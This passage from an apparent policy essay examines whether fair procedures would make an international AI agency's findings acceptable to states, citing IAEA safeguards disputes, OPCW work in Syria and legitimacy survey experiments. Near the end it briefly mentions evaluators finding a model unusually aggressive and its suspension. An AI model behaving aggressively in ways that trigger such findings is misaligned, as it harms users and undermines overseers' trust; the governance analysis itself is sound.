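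## Whether these checks make findings more acceptable to states

If an AI agency spent 91 days on tests, replies and votes, it would do so partly in the hope that governments more readily accept findings they think were reached fairly. Reasons, reviews and replies can correct mistakes without persuading governments, because a government can know that a finding is right and still reject it.

Acceptance also means something different for each audience. An accused state accepts a finding when it stops disputing the facts and acts on them. Undecided states, which have no stake in the model, accept it when they vote or regulate as if it were true. A developer accepts it when it changes what it sells and hands over its next model for testing. Good procedure might persuade only one of these audiences.

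### How the IAEA came to judge whole states

The longest-running evidence comes from a dispute about how the IAEA decides where to look. Until the 1990s its staff planned inspections one facility at a time, using fixed criteria for how often and how thoroughly to inspect, based on the type of plant and the nuclear material in it. Two countries with identical reactors therefore got much the same treatment. This was fair in an obvious way, but inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme while checking the sites it had declared.

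The agency responded by looking at each country as a whole, an approach it called the state-level concept from 2005. Yukiya Amano, then director-general, set out the steps in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Staff first list every technically plausible path by which a country could get material for a bomb. A country with only a reactor, for example, could extract plutonium from spent fuel at a hidden plant. For each path, staff decide what they would need to detect, rank these aims by importance and choose measures, such as taking samples at research institutes, for a safeguards plan specific to the country.

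Six factors shape the plan:

- the country's agreements with the IAEA and the agency's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry
- its own system for keeping track of nuclear material
- whether measures such as unannounced inspections are practical there
- how well it cooperates
- the agency's experience of working there

An inspection plan can make a large difference to a country. Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium. If IAEA staff are satisfied that a country has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, they can cut inspections of the reactor from four a year to one. If they are not satisfied of this about a neighbour with the same kind of reactor, the neighbour may still get four and will want to know why.

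An AI agency would face a similar choice. It could give every developer the same tests for the same length of time, or test a company more intensively if it had once hidden a strong checkpoint. Tailored testing would probably find more but would be harder to defend to the company singled out.

### The objections of 2012

The IAEA had used tailored plans since 2001 for countries about which it had no remaining doubts, and in 2010 its safeguards department set out to extend the concept to every state. Russia made the first serious challenge in 2012. Other governments shared some of its concerns at that year's General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members. They feared the staff would make political and subjective judgments about countries, and they wanted clearer definitions. They also asked what authority the secretariat had to extend the concept without approval from the board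 or the conference. Rockwood, then a senior lawyer at the agency, describes a tone of suspicion, with hints that staff were settling matters "behind closed doors".

The conference asked for an explanation, and Amano supplied 11 pages in August 2013 and a much longer supplement a year later. In *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), several American and Russian experts examined what was still missing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and a Moscow research centre brought the experts together, and the Initiative published their papers.

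| Complaint in 2012 | Amano's answer in 2013 | What the experts still wanted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's judgments would be subjective or political | Staff assess the six factors objectively and don't use them to grade states | An account of how staff assess each factor and keep their judgments consistent |
| Key terms lack definitions | Three objectives common to all states, and the steps of the analysis | Measurable targets for detecting undeclared material |
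| The staff decide in private | A description of the internal process | More detail on how staff reach conclusions, and on results state by state |
| Member states never approved the concept | An invitation to the board to "take note" of the report | Reports on changes while the staff are still developing them |

Amano answered the concern about subjectivity with an assurance that readers could not check. One of the six factors is a country's cooperation, which includes how promptly it sends its declarations. A late declaration may result from obstruction or from an understaffed ministry, and IAEA staff have to decide which.

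### Too late, too little or beside the point

Amano wrote his explanation of the concept late, when 53 countries already had their own plans. The American and Russian experts were frustrated with how the secretariat had reported to its members. Two of them, Valery Bytchkov and Jill Cooley, urged the secretariat to describe new methods as they developed, instead of presenting them "as a fait accompli".

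The explanation was also incomplete. Amano described the method in general, but the staff didn't show a country its own plan, since a government that saw it would learn which paths the inspectors watched least. Bytchkov and Cooley added that nobody independent had assessed whether the plans worked. The IAEA had published reasons for its general method but had not offered states an outside review of the plans or a chance to answer them, so the episode is a poor test of what all four checks could do together.

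Rockwood thought the argument was really about the IAEA's authority, because some governments were using it to deny that the agency may look for undeclared material in a country that hasn't accepted the additional protocol. If they prevailed, she warned, a state such as Iran could stop the agency from investigating signs of secret work. She argued that they were wrong about the law, because paragraph 2 of the model safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to ensure that safeguards are applied to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. The agreement's negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what a state reported. Between 1991 and 1993 the board had also told the staff to check whether South Africa's and North Korea's declarations were complete.

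The law professor Dan Joyner called this reading revisionist in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood*. Paragraph 2 applies only "in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, and nearly all the other terms are about checking declared material. The exception is the special inspection, for which the IAEA normally needs the state's consent. In Joyner's view, the board can't enlarge a treaty between the agency and a state by passing resolutions. He also thought Rockwood's reading would make the additional protocol pointless. According to Rockwood's article, however, the protocol gives inspectors better tools for a duty they already had.

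The rejected proposal is good evidence for Rockwood, because negotiators who wanted the narrower duty could have accepted it. Joyner's best evidence is that inspectors worked for twenty years as though they had only the narrower duty. But both writers agree that the dispute was about what the IAEA may do, and even a clear description of its methods could not settle that. Joyner also thought the IAEA's broad legal claims were reducing states' trust in it. The model agreement lets a state take a question of interpretation to arbitration, but no government seems to have done so over this question.

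Rockwood's account explains Russia's later conduct better than a misunderstanding does. In May 2026 Kondratenkov, speaking for Russia at a conference reviewing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, said that the use of state-level approaches "remains merely an experiment" until the agency's leaders submit a comprehensive report to the board for a decision (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). By then the board had received two reports on the concept, and the staff had drawn up plans for 132 countries by the end of 2019. Kondratenkov had also attended some of the American and Russian experts' meetings as an observer, so he had probably heard more explanation than most diplomats do.

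His demand still has a reasonable procedural basis. Amano had asked the board only to take note of his 2013 report, and taking note commits members to neither approval nor disapproval. This spared the secretariat a possible defeat but left no decision on the concept that anyone could cite. An AI secretariat should put its testing methods to its board before applying them to anyone. The treaty could let the methods take effect unless two-thirds of the members rejected them within 60 days, so that no single government could block them. A government would then struggle to call the methods an experiment 13 years later.

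Russia's opposition hurt the IAEA less than its lawyers might have feared. Staff continued their work, and in July 2019 the agency announced a project to standardise how they judge a country's capabilities, which suggests that the critics had found a weakness. The American and Russian experts agreed about most things, and their disagreements were often not along national lines. Explanations seem to persuade people more when they can ask questions and aren't under instructions from their governments.

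### Syria before and after December 2024

An accused government is the hardest to persuade. The OPCW's work in Syria comes close to an experiment on how such a government responds to findings, because the government changed while the procedure stayed the same.

Under President Bashar al-Assad, Syria denied every allegation, kept the Investigation and Identification Team out of the country and rejected its reports. Russia also rejected them, arguing that only the UN Security Council could assign blame and that OPCW members had exceeded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018 when they gave their staff that task. More evidence couldn't have answered Russia's objection, because Russia objected to the team's existence. Assad's government didn't help even with the Marea investigation, in which the team blamed Islamic State.

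Syria also remained silent about the chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita. In June 2024 the secretariat invited it to submit any concrete information and to meet the team wherever it liked. While waiting for an answer, the investigators searched Syria's earlier letters and speeches for anything that could count as a response. The OPCW reports that they found a Syrian ambassador's argument from March 2022 that a chemical attack in an open valley would have been militarily futile.

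Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus with a member of the team, the first to enter Syria, and the new president promised investigators full access. In September 2025 officials handed over documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with any of the team's investigations.

The team's mandate, methods and standard of proof were the same throughout, so better procedure can't explain the change. Syria's new leaders had fought Assad, and a report that blamed his air force did them little harm. A finding against fighters who now serve the government would be a much better test of whether the leaders accept the team's work.

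Careful procedure did help indirectly, by preserving evidence until a willing government took power. The OPCW had kept the cylinder from Kafr Zeita, and the team compiled its records so that courts could use them later. An AI agency could preserve a sealed model in the same way, but it would benefit less from waiting. A finding that a government accepts eight years late may help establish who was responsible, but it won't keep a dangerous model off the market.

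The team's reports may have had more effect on undecided states. In 2018, 24 OPCW members voted against having the staff identify attackers. In 2021, after the team had published two reports, only 15 voted against suspending Syria's rights, a harsher measure. Support for the IAEA board's resolutions on Iran also grew from one vote to the next.

This is weak evidence. The two OPCW votes were about different questions, many members abstained in the second, and Syria had by then ignored the council's deadline. Some governments may have changed sides because of that defiance rather than the reports. Even so, governments with no side to defend could cite the reports when they voted.

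### What citizens say about procedure

Survey experiments can separate causes that occur together in diplomatic history. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned respondents to seven groups. Six groups read a short favourable description of an organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and the seventh read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. Each respondent did this for the UN's work on security, the UN's work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund.

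| What the description praised | Procedure or results | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decisions | Procedure | 0.460 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Fair sharing of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Solving problems | Results | 0.368 |
| An equal say for countries | Procedure | 0.256 |

The three descriptions of procedures raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three about results by 0.43, a difference too small to show which kind had more effect. All six effects were statistically significant but modest. The largest about equalled the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund among people who had read none of the descriptions.

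The results also differed by subject. For the UN's security work, the closest of the three to an AI agency's, only openness and support for democracy had a significant effect, and for climate change nothing did. Each comparison used only part of the data, so Dellmuth and colleagues could have missed smaller effects.

None of the six descriptions matches a right of reply, a scientific review or an appeal. Fair procedure here meant an equal say for each country, which is closer to a voting rule than to any of these checks. Respondents also read about an organisation in general, not about a ruling against their own country. People tend to think a procedure is fairer when they like its result, and an AI agency's findings would often be unwelcome to someone.

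A second experiment varied how much power an organisation had. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, surveyed 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States about four versions of a "Global Climate Conference". In the weakest, countries decided by consensus and national parliaments had to approve the result. In the strongest, a majority decided and the result applied automatically.

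On average, the conference's power made no significant difference to whether people thought it legitimate, though they understood that a stronger conference left their own country with less control. The margins of error were wide. In Germany, going from the weakest version to the strongest could have lowered the share who agreed that the conference serves an important role by 15 percentage points or raised it by 3. In the United States, the range ran from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 13. An agency whose findings had automatic consequences might therefore lose substantial public support or none.

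People who considered the conference democratic and effective also considered it more legitimate. This is only a correlation, because Anderson and colleagues did not vary either quality, and someone who already likes climate agreements may call the conference democratic for that reason. Among those who called it undemocratic, the most common complaint was that undemocratic countries took part, which an agency open to every state couldn't fix with better procedure.

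Both surveys polled citizens, not governments, and neither covered China or Russia. A foreign minister also has to consider alliances, trade and how a rival might use a concession. Public opinion matters most where voters can punish a government for ignoring a finding against a national company.

### Whose idea of fairness

Some lawyers doubt that global administrative law deserves acceptance. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni argued in *Co-option and Resistance* (2005) that powerful states and companies shape international institutions and the procedural law around them. Fair hearings can then make unfair rules look respectable without changing them.

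This criticism would apply to AI thresholds, because the countries with the leading developers would have the most influence over what counts as dangerous. Suppose they set a threshold that covered models with published weights but not equally capable models kept on companies' own servers. A small developer that published its model's weights could receive full reasons, an impartial review and a patient hearing and still lose, because these checks mainly test whether the staff applied the threshold correctly.

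The British public lawyer Carol Harlow raised a different objection in *Global Administrative Law* (2006). She doubted that a universal set of administrative principles existed or would be desirable. The principles usually proposed come largely from Western legal systems, and spreading them risks moving decisions from politics to lawyers and courts. Procedure also takes resources. A government with its own AI institute could probably reply to a draft finding in ten days, but most UN members have no such institute and would struggle to judge whether that government's reply was sound.

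Chimni also thought that weaker states could use the same law to resist stronger ones. Stewart's work on disregard supports this. Powerful governments and companies can already make themselves heard, so formal rights matter most to those whom global bodies would otherwise ignore.

Governments that distrust Western institutions also ask for these protections when they or their partners are accused. Kondratenkov called on the IAEA to respect the presumption of innocence and to use only information that it would "defend in an open debate". Iran complained that the IAEA had made new claims without first raising them with Iran. These demands may be tactical, but governments that make them can't easily dismiss hearings as a foreign imposition.

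The critics are right that procedure can't repair an unfair threshold and that many states couldn't use their rights without help. A treaty could have all members, not just a board, adopt the thresholds. The agency could also recruit its staff widely and pay for a team of independent evaluators to advise governments that have none of their own. The OPCW drew the investigators for its Kafr Zeita report from all five of its regional groups. The richest states would still have an advantage, but the others could check a finding before they voted on it.

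### Developers

A developer can obey a finding without accepting it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 on the US government's orders but later disputed the danger. An international agency would have to rely on national governments to enforce its findings.

Developers that have a choice may agree with evaluators about one model and still not give them access to the next. Anthropic's analysis, like AISI's, found that Mythos 5 was unusually aggressive, and few accused governments have conceded as much. But by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

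Developers probably care most about whether their rivals get the same treatment, since a delay does less harm to a company whose competitors also have to wait. This is a guess based on their commercial position, because nobody has surveyed them. If it is right, tailored testing would cause an AI agency as much trouble as tailored inspections caused the IAEA, unless the agency published its rule for tailoring. The rule might be, for example, that a company that withholds a checkpoint gets twice the usual testing time for its next two models. Every developer could then predict how the agency would treat it, and its competitors could check that the staff had followed the rule.
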